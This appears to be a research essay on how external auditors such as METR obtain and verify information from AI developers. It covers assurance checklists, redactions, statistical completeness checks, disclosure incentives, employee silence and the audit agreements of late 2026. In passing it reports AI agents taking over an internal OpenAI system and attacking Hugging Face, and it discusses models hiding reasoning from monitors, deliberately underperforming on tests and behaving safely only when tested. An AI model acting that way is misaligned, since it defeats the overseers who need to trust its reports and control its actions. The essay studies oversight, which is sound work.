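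A selected sample gives less warning, since every record in it may be genuine. Literal answers are even harder to notice. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that none of the exceptions it was aware of involved an apparent active attempt to hide something from a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. The reviewers replied in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the model often seemed to rationalise incomplete work, for example by calling a problem "expected", and they saw this as some sign of a tendency to obscure what was going on. Anthropic's sentence may be accurate, but it is more reassuring without the reviewers' reply than with it.

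Ordinary repair work can erase records that an auditor needs. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI's staff were repairing the weakness that had let its agents take over an internal system. They switched to a fresh copy of the system, which by OpenAI's account erased all the messages that agents had left there. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to destroy evidence. METR asked for and received one transcript from before that date. For the rest, it had OpenAI's attestation that no critical steps in the incident were missing, which it could no longer check for itself.

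An auditor may also lack information because the company never recorded it. A company that does not log incidents can truthfully report that it knows of none. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, which would make its statements about finding no concerning incidents more convincing.

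False statements are at the bottom of the table because an auditor who receives a plausible false answer may well move on, whereas one who receives no answer knows to keep asking.

### Getting the developer to commit itself

An auditor cannot request a document that it has no reason to think exists. Assurances from the developer partly solve this problem. The auditor writes down the assumptions its conclusion depends on and asks the developer to confirm or deny each one. To keep something important hidden, somebody at the developer then has to make a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent.

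METR used a list of this kind, its "assurance checklist", in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the method as new. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring results were not misleading. Outsiders cannot fully judge whether that confidence was justified. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato said that the public report left out details and specific wording of the checklist, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

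In a later evaluation, published in November 2025, METR listed its main assumptions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, alongside a summary of OpenAI's assurances. METR assumed, for instance, that training had not taught the model to hide relevant information. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of nothing that contradicted METR's core results.

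METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. Its own results gave one of them some indirect support. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. The figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. The model's result was in line with the trend, and a model with heavily suppressed abilities should have fallen below it. But the margin of error ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so moderate suppression could have gone unnoticed.

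For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire it had completed before (METR, 2026). In both this evaluation and the earlier one, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

The checklist of ten assumptions that METR sent to Anthropic in 2025 is public, but Anthropic's answers are not. Several of the assumptions concern the model's chain of thought. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had altered or summarised this text, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming. Such a penalty might teach a model to stop writing these thoughts down while still acting on them.

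Another assumption, a catch-all, is that Anthropic had shared any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. Without this assumption, a company could answer every specific question correctly and still leave out the most important fact.

Many of the statements cover only what the developer knows, so a company that had never looked for a problem could honestly confirm them. In one case, METR closed this loophole by asking Anthropic to confirm both that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected such behaviour. METR also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

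Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. The episode is consistent with an honest mistake, since the staff themselves found and reported the evidence against their first answer. But that answer would probably have stood if METR had not asked for details.

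The correction mattered to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, which was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. Training pressure on the chain of thought makes this more plausible. METR still considered such reasoning unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

### Asking other people, and reading the original

To check the answers, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen them and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's.

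Suppose one in five of the relevant employees knew that one of the company's answers was wrong. If METR picked interviewees at random and they all spoke frankly, it would miss the problem 80% of the time with one interview and about 11% of the time with ten. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, and may be the employees most comfortable with what the company has said.

METR had two other ways to look for disagreement. It had permission to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen while testing an early version of Opus 4, which gave METR a source outside Anthropic. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. This answer is useful, but Anthropic would have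 given the same one if an employee had a concern and was afraid to raise it.

An auditor can check redactions more directly by reading the unredacted original. Anthropic gave METR both the full and public versions of its 2025 report. METR looked at how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly weighed them against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, justified on balance and accurately marked. Accurate marks assure readers that the rest of the text is complete.

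For the Opus 4.6 report, METR examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. It also thought part of another passage could be made public with little downside. These are minor complaints, but only someone who had read the unredacted text could have made them. In its risk document on Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic committed to asking all its internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

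### Evidence that never reached the report

An auditor who compares two versions of a document can see what the company removed, but not what was left out of both. METR acknowledged this limit in March 2026. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers contained information that was absent from the report. METR did not review whether each omission was justified.

Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

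Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan of its training environments, meant to find any that might reward a model for seeking power, had failed on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic review by hand and found that the unscanned environments did not seem more worrying than the rest. This finding removed much of METR's uncertainty and, together with other private information, led METR to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. Neither the scan's failure nor the manual review appeared in Anthropic's report.

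METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes the clearest case of a report diverging from its evidence. Anthropic had concluded, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

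Five of the 16 people had at first given an answer other than "unlikely", as Anthropic had already disclosed in another public document. Staff then contacted those five to clarify what they had meant. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR concluded that the published sentence was inaccurate, because only 15 of the 16 had eventually answered "unlikely".

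The follow-up may also have introduced bias. Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Even the lowest option on the form was only somewhat reassuring, because it covered any chance below 50%.

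This looks more like a miscount than concealment, because Anthropic published that five people had first answered differently and gave METR the detail that exposed the error. But the mistake favoured the company's conclusion, and nobody outside could have found it from the published documents. METR (2026) released its original review along with a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original.

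METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep other evidence out of the report, including results from internal test suites and from monitoring for faster AI progress. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

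In the October 2025 review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. The estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. They were also among the few redacted details that METR considered important to its assessment, so the public had to rely on METR on this point, while METR was itself relying on Anthropic.

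### Testing whether a set of records is complete

An auditor can sometimes measure how much is missing by taking random items from one source and checking whether each has a counterpart in the records that staff supplied. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched its final set of about 1,300 transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action behind 93 of them. It traced six more to an agent in the set but could not find the action, often because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased part of it. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

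To see what such a result proves, suppose first that the auditor finds no gaps at all. Let p be the share of relevant records that is missing. The chance that one randomly chosen item has its counterpart is 1 − p, and the chance that all n items do is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out any value of p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

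(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 30 checks without a gap, up to about 10% of the records could still be missing. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 checks and 1% after 300.

METR had one untraced message, so it can't use 3/n as the upper bound on the share of gaps, because that formula assumes the sample has none. The auditor has to include the chance of finding exactly one gap and solve (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05, which gives about 4.7%. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Its best estimate from the sample would be 99%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is only a little over 95%. METR separately estimated that a bit over 90% of the activity appears in the transcripts.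 For that measure, if the seven messages without an exact action all count as gaps, the upper bound on the missing share is about 13%.

The method exposes large gaps quickly. If 70% of the records are missing, five random checks will find at least one gap more than 99% of the time. When METR tried the method on the earlier transcripts that OpenAI's staff had selected, 15 of the 100 random messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the author of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI's larger check used about 300 such messages and estimated that roughly 30% of the activity had been supplied.

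The bound depends on every item having the same chance of selection, so it fails if staff choose the sample. Suppose 1,000 records should exist and 300 are missing. Even honest staff, asked for 100 examples, can only choose from the 700 they have, so all 100 will pass. Using the formula, the auditor would then conclude that at most about 3% of the records are missing, when 30% are.

Random sampling does not help if the list being sampled is incomplete. METR's list of messages also came from OpenAI, although it was a copy of a whole section of the data store rather than a selection of messages that staff considered relevant. OpenAI estimated that this section held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same system, but agents had also communicated through other channels. METR's understanding was consistent with the 95% estimate, but METR did not investigate it carefully.

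Random checks are also poor at catching someone who wants to hide one particular record. If one record out of 1,300 is missing, 100 random checks will miss it 92% of the time. To find it, an auditor needs a reason to look in that place, such as a remark in an interview or a document that refers to something nobody has handed over.

### Proven concealment, in AI and elsewhere

There appears to be no proven public case of an AI developer's staff concealing something from a safety auditor. In its work at OpenAI and Anthropic, METR documented selected data, a corrected answer, a miscounted survey and records lost during a repair. In each case, the developer's staff supplied information that helped reveal the problem, which they would have had little reason to do if they were trying to hide it.

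That is weak evidence that concealment is rare, because few audits have had enough access to detect it. Even if ten audits were certain to expose any concealment and all found none, by the same calculation as before, concealment could still occur in up to 26% of such audits. Real audits are far from certain to expose it, and confidentiality agreements may stop auditors from publishing what they suspect.

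In a proven case from the car industry, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference with portable equipment, and the results came out in 2014. Repeating the official laboratory test would not have exposed the software, so measurements had to be taken under conditions that the company did not control. For more than a year, Volkswagen's staff gave regulators false technical explanations. In August 2015, an employee told Californian officials the truth against instructions from superiors, and the company formally admitted the cheating in September. Volkswagen pleaded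 guilty in 2017 to charges that included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents when they expected an investigation.

The case against Boeing over its 737 MAX largely concerned half-truths and omissions. The aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the company had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for pilot-training requirements. He and a colleague did not correct the group's understanding, and its final training report and the pilots' manuals left out MCAS. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that the two technical pilots had deceived the group. The evidence included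 internal chat messages from 2016. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the lower speeds, but the people writing the training requirements did not know. Prosecutors charged only one of the two technical pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

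## Why do staff and managers hold information back?

The gaps that METR found at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have had more ordinary explanations than those at Volkswagen and Boeing, where engineers and technical pilots had something to hide. People sometimes withhold information because of company policy, because of how they expect outsiders to read the results, or because they would rather not be the ones to raise a problem.

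### What developers want to protect

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because training methods are valuable and easy to copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that learns such a method can train an equally capable model for less money. OpenAI left the model's architecture (its internal structure) out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 and gave competition as one reason.

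Bucknall and colleagues list what developers may want to keep private and, separately, what evaluators need. The two lists largely coincide.

| Information | Why a developer keeps it private | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model | To run white-box tests |
| Architecture and training methods | Rivals could copy them | To work out why a behaviour arose and whether a fix deals with the cause |
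| Training data | It is costly to collect and may contain personal or copyrighted material | To tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer |
| Details of safeguards | Attackers could use them to get round the safeguards | To test whether the safeguards work |
| A version without safeguards | It could do harm if it leaked | To measure the most dangerous things the model can do |
| The exact version under test | It may give away other secrets | To know whether the results apply to the version that customers use |

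Researchers reported that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this looks less impressive once you know that people had posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, which the model may have seen in training. An auditor without access to the training data cannot tell whether it had.

Most of the reasons in the table are sound reasons not to publish information, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on the developer's own machines. For example, a description of a safeguard's weak points would help an attacker, but an auditor who cannot see it will either have to rediscover those weak points or miss them. Model weights call for more caution because a leak cannot be undone, but auditors can run tests on them without being able to copy them.

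Other motives are harder to defend. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims or hide the mishandling of personal data. A developer may also benefit from being vague about model versions, since it could show evaluators a cautious model and sell customers a more permissive one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would let evaluators check for a swap without learning anything about how the model works.

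Customer privacy is a sound reason to hold back some information. Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical details or business plans, and data protection law may restrict who a company can show them to. But an auditor who wants to know how often a safeguard failed can often work from counts, or from records without names.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court. In the United States, a company that shows such a communication to an outsider usually gives up the privilege, so its lawyers may keep their analysis of an incident from auditors even if they have nothing to hide. However, in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up a related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit when it showed that material to its financial auditor. Privilege also does not cover the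 underlying facts. A developer can withhold a lawyer's memo about a break-in, but the system logs do not become privileged just because the lawyer read them.

Developers also fear that evaluators will carry what they learn to a rival. People familiar with the talks over what evaluators may publish told Reuters in October 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had this worry. One of these people said the measures under discussion included having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is plausible because a few organisations work for several developers, and METR has people at both companies. Even without taking a document, an evaluator could help a rival by remembering that a certain training method works. Reuters does not report that any evaluator has done this. A ban on working for two developers at once would reduce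 the risk, but there are few experienced evaluators, and those who see only one company cannot compare its practices with another's.

The hardest disputes arise when the information a developer wants to keep secret is also evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model, which leads to arguments and redactions. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI redacted some of the context on how it had trained the model behind most of the attack. Readers need that kind of detail to work out whether training caused the behaviour.

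According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. An employee could reveal a valuable method while reporting a danger, but the same argument would apply to almost any report about how a model works, including the ones auditors most need.

### What auditors keep from developers

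Evaluators have secrets of their own, which complicates their requests for openness. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E what the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅.

The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to withhold information that the owner requires.

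An evaluator's most important secret is usually its test questions. If they get into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. These leaks can happen by accident, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer might also deliberately train its model to underperform on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

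An evaluator can have good reason to hide even the scoring method from the developer. Suppose the evaluator scores a filter only by the share of harmful requests it blocks. A developer who knows this can make the filter block nearly everything, which raises the score and makes the product useless. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which they think depended on knowing the test procedure in detail.

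Developers want to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and keeping confidential material safe. They can check by monitoring the evaluators' work, but this exposes the test questions. Evaluators who use a model through the developer's servers have to trust the company's word that it is not recording them. For this reason, ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of their reasoning puzzles and withheld the fully private set.

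Evaluators can also lose the help of staff by keeping their own methods secret. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic employees who realised, on reading the final report of an early audit by METR, that they could have helped it find more if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a developer's staff often know best how to test their own model, but they think evaluators could get much of the benefit from deeper access instead. Evaluators may then have to rediscover things that staff already know, which Bucknall and colleagues consider acceptable for the sake of independence. Evaluators can also avoid some of this repeated work by telling engineers which ability they want to measure while keeping the actual questions secret.

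Trask and colleagues propose keeping the questions private by running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before the test, the enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides use it to check that this is the software they agreed to. The developer then sends in the model's weights, and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall scores and shuts down.

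An early trial in 2024 involved Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was set up. But the model (GPT-2) and the biology questions used to test it were already public, so neither side was risking a secret. Both sides did risk secrets in the 2026 pilot, in which Google supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and outside groups tested it with private questions. Some questions came from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute wrote others.

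The enclave's guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied mainly on the chip makers' honesty. Half of the paper's authors work at Google. The method also suits fixed lists of questions better than open-ended inquiry. It cannot replace an interview or a search through incident records, where auditors do not know in advance what to look for.

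### Why a company may gain from silence

A developer's managers also have to consider how outsiders will interpret what they release. Economists have a standard model of how people decide what to disclose, which they developed for sellers and investors rather than for AI.

Suppose several companies have each measured their product's quality as a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. Each company can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one, and it wants outsiders to think as well of its product as possible. If every company stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so any company with a higher score would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that the silent companies scored below 0.5 and would assume an average of 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, outsiders would lower their estimate again,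 and so on until only a company with the worst possible score had no reason to publish.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out the argument. If the argument applied fully to AI developers, they would publish their safety results without being asked.

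Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops early if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has any evidence. A company with a bad score can then stay silent and look like one that never ran the test.

To see how much a company can hide, let q be the probability that it has a score. Companies that have one stay silent if it is below some threshold t. Companies without a score make up a share 1 − q of the total, and their average quality is 1/2. Companies that are hiding a score make up a share qt, and their average quality is t/2. Outsiders who see only silence therefore estimate the quality as

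[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / (1 − q + qt).

A company whose score is exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t must equal this estimate. Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

If 80% of companies have a score, t is about 0.31, and every company with a lower score stays silent. Outsiders rate all silent companies at 0.31. This overrates the companies that are hiding a score and, on average, underrates those that never had one, whose average quality is 0.5.

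| Chance that a company has a score (q) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The more likely a company is to have a score, the lower the score must be before the company hides it. Companies that have a score are therefore less likely to hide it, and a company that still says nothing looks more suspicious. An auditor can use this by first establishing whether a test took place, because a company known to have a result can no longer pass for one that has none. METR did this in 2025 when it asked Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have caught deliberate underperformance.

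AI developers fit the model only in part. The model assumes that nobody lies, but an auditor can verify only some of what a developer tells it. It also assumes that a company loses nothing by publishing. If publishing gives away trade secrets worth 0.1 on the same scale, a company known to have a score will publish only if the score is above 0.2, because a company at 0.2 would get 0.1 whether it published or not. Some companies then stay silent to protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot easily tell them from companies hiding a bad result.

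The model also treats q as fixed, but a developer can decide not to run a test whose result might embarrass it. An auditor cannot solve this by requesting existing results, so it has to ask the developer to run the test or run its own. A real safety record also contains many results, so a developer can publish dozens of favourable ones and leave out one bad one, and its report will still look thorough.

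Managers may also care about more than what outsiders think of their product. Some want their models to be safe and value criticism, and a company that expects many more audits has reason to protect its reputation for candour. Anthropic disclosed that five employees had first given less reassuring answers in its survey, which is hard to explain if the company only wanted to look good.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives a rough idea of how developers respond to voluntary requests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies the institute graded completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Outsiders could be fairly sure that all nine knew their own safety policies, so by the unravelling argument, all nine should have answered.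 The four that didn't may have had poor answers, but they may also have distrusted the institute, lacked staff time, or expected their customers not to care.

### What keeps individual employees quiet

Even if a developer wants to cooperate, its employees may not. The simplest reason is lack of time. In a study of a furniture maker by the management researcher Amy Edmondson, two of the 53 teams sampled kept saying they wanted to take part but never returned any forms, and they blamed busy schedules. An auditor in her position could not easily have told whether such a team was overworked or avoiding the questions.

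Employees may also be unsure what they are allowed to say. An engineer who answers a question about training methods may breach a confidentiality agreement, so unless a manager has made the limits clear, it is safer to say "I'd have to check." A busy engineer may then never get round to checking.

Loyalty and fear of blame are harder to observe, but researchers have studied them in other industries. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. In an earlier study of hospitals, Edmondson found that nurses in one team reported medication errors readily, while a nurse in another team at the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!"

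At the furniture maker, 427 people in 51 teams rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also rated how often their team shared information, sought feedback and did other things that help a team learn. Edmondson then asked managers outside each team, who received its work, for their own ratings.

Edmondson found that psychological safety accounted for 63% of the differences between teams in this learning behaviour when members rated the behaviour, and 35% when the outside managers did. The lower figure is more trustworthy, since people who like their team may rate everything about it highly. Confidence in the team's ability explained little beyond what psychological safety already did. She measured everything at about the same time in one company, so she could not show that feeling safe made people more open. Talking about mistakes may instead make teams feel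 safe.

Teams in the same company also differed a good deal. About 39% of the variation in individual answers on psychological safety came from differences between teams. An auditor who meets one frank team at a developer can't assume the next will be equally frank. Openness within a team also doesn't guarantee openness to outsiders, because people who trust one another may protect one another.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at the beliefs behind silence. They began with interviews in a large company, used a survey to check whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere, and then developed and tested questions to measure five of them. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson writes that the interviews covered more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech company, at all levels. The summary *Implicit voice theories* (2012)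 lists the five beliefs, which amount to the following:

- Managers identify with the way things are done, so they will take criticism of it personally.
- Employees need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem.
- Employees should not go over their boss's head.
- Employees should not embarrass their boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a person's career.

Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs were widespread and helped predict silence even after accounting for other known factors. Only the last belief is plainly about punishment. People sometimes experience their reluctance less as fear than as "a sense of inappropriateness", according to the paper as quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. An employee who feels this way may sincerely tell an auditor that nobody is afraid to speak.

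Talking to an auditor can conflict with several of these beliefs. The auditor may report to senior managers or the public, so an employee who describes a problem goes over the boss's head and may embarrass the boss. The belief about solid data may be especially harmful, because auditors often need to hear vague worries to investigate. An engineer who thinks a test result looks odd may wait to be sure, and the audit may be over by then.

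The interviews also showed that employees held back ideas for improving the company's work, not just bad news. Auditors should therefore be cautious about treating silence as a sign of guilt. An employee who doesn't volunteer something may think it's trivial, or that mentioning it is someone else's job.

Edmondson describes a study by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison, who interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, pharmaceuticals and advertising. The employees' most common reasons for staying silent were fear of being seen negatively and fear of damaging relationships at work. Detert and Treviño's *Speaking up to higher-ups* (2010) drew on 89 interviews in four units of a high-tech multinational, two of which did research and development. It found that leaders at many levels, from direct supervisors to senior managers, influenced whether employees thought they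 could speak up. An engineer whose own manager encourages openness may therefore still doubt that senior managers want it.

These studies are about employees speaking to managers and colleagues, not to external auditors. Some employees may find an auditor easier to talk to, because an auditor has no say over their promotion. Others may see any criticism in front of an outsider as disloyal. None of the studies tested which reaction is more common.

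### When auditors do not ask

Information can also stay hidden because an auditor is reluctant to ask for it. Bennett and Hatfield (2013), in *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, surveyed junior financial auditors, who often have to question much older and more experienced managers at the company under audit. According to *The Impact of the Social Mismatch*, a summary from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), all of the auditors surveyed had been in a meeting where the manager seemed to be getting annoyed at being interrupted.

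Bennett and Hatfield then ran an experiment with graduate students who had worked at least one busy season at an accounting firm. The students had to resolve differences between a company's records and those of its customers. An accountant played the company's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts, and had information the students might need. The students had to decide for themselves whether to ask for it.

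When the controller was close to their own age and experience, 83% of the students went to ask questions, but only 35% did when the controller was older and more experienced. It made no difference whether the older controller was polite or tried to intimidate them with remarks about how simple the matter was. When students could ask by email instead, 69% requested more evidence.

About half of the auditors who failed to collect all the evidence described their work vaguely or inappropriately, so a supervisor reading their notes would probably not have noticed the gap. The company's staff had withheld nothing in these cases, but the audit lacked evidence that the auditors could have obtained by asking one question.

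The participants were students in a staged exercise, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real audits, but interviews with working auditors suggest that the problem exists there too. Carlisle, Gimbar and Jenkins (2023), in *Auditor-Client Interactions*, interviewed 22 junior and mid-level auditors and found a deep-rooted imbalance of power between them and the staff of the companies they audited. Insight Magazine reports that every interviewee had had a negative experience with such staff.

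Some staff under audit also know auditing better than the auditors do. CPA Ontario, a Canadian accounting body, describes former auditors who had moved to audited companies and used their knowledge to anticipate problems and talk to the auditors early, so that there would be no "surprises". This can make an audit more efficient, but it also lets a company explain an awkward fact before the auditor has formed a view of it.

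This problem could be smaller or larger in AI auditing than in financial auditing. METR's investigators at OpenAI were experienced researchers and repeatedly asked for more data. But few outsiders know as much about a model as the engineers who trained it, so even a senior auditor may worry about asking a naive question. As large consultancies enter the field, they may also send junior staff to question those engineers, as accounting firms do with their clients.

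### What AI developers' own staff report

None of these studies examined AI developers, and there appears to be no published study of why developers' staff withhold information from auditors. The existing research is about the wider question of whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running an anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, how staff evaluate concerns and which channels they know about, but the topics AIWI lists do not include auditors. The results will need careful reading, because people with a grievance may be more likely to answer and AIWI can only partly verify where respondents work.

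Older evidence shows that some staff have had serious worries. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reported on a study for the US government. A co-author of the study told him that workers' level of concern was "difficult to overstate". Most of the arrangements that now let auditors speak to staff did not yet exist.

AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. They may have feared retaliation, expected internal complaints to achieve nothing, or already complained internally. The count leaves out anyone who said nothing, so it cannot show how common silence is.

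Formal rules may not remove these worries. OpenAI has a published policy prohibiting retaliation against employees who raise concerns. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the company's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Beliefs about speaking up may also be slow to change. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, says employees absorb them over time from their dealings with authority, and many engineers will have formed theirs in earlier jobs.

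## What do the agreements of late 2026 let auditors see, ask and publish?

People have judged the agreements of late 2026 against promises made by two chief executives. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in an essay that AI developers bring external evaluators inside their companies, as a first step towards moderating the pace of development. According to Reuters, he wanted the evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

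Both phrases can be interpreted in different ways. Employees can usually search internal documents, follow other teams' discussions and ask colleagues questions without needing permission, but many companies keep sensitive projects from most of their staff. An evaluator with editorial independence may write every sentence of a report while the developer still decides what evidence it can include.

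*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle was that the developer should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. According to Reuters, OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings, while developers would protect sensitive information.

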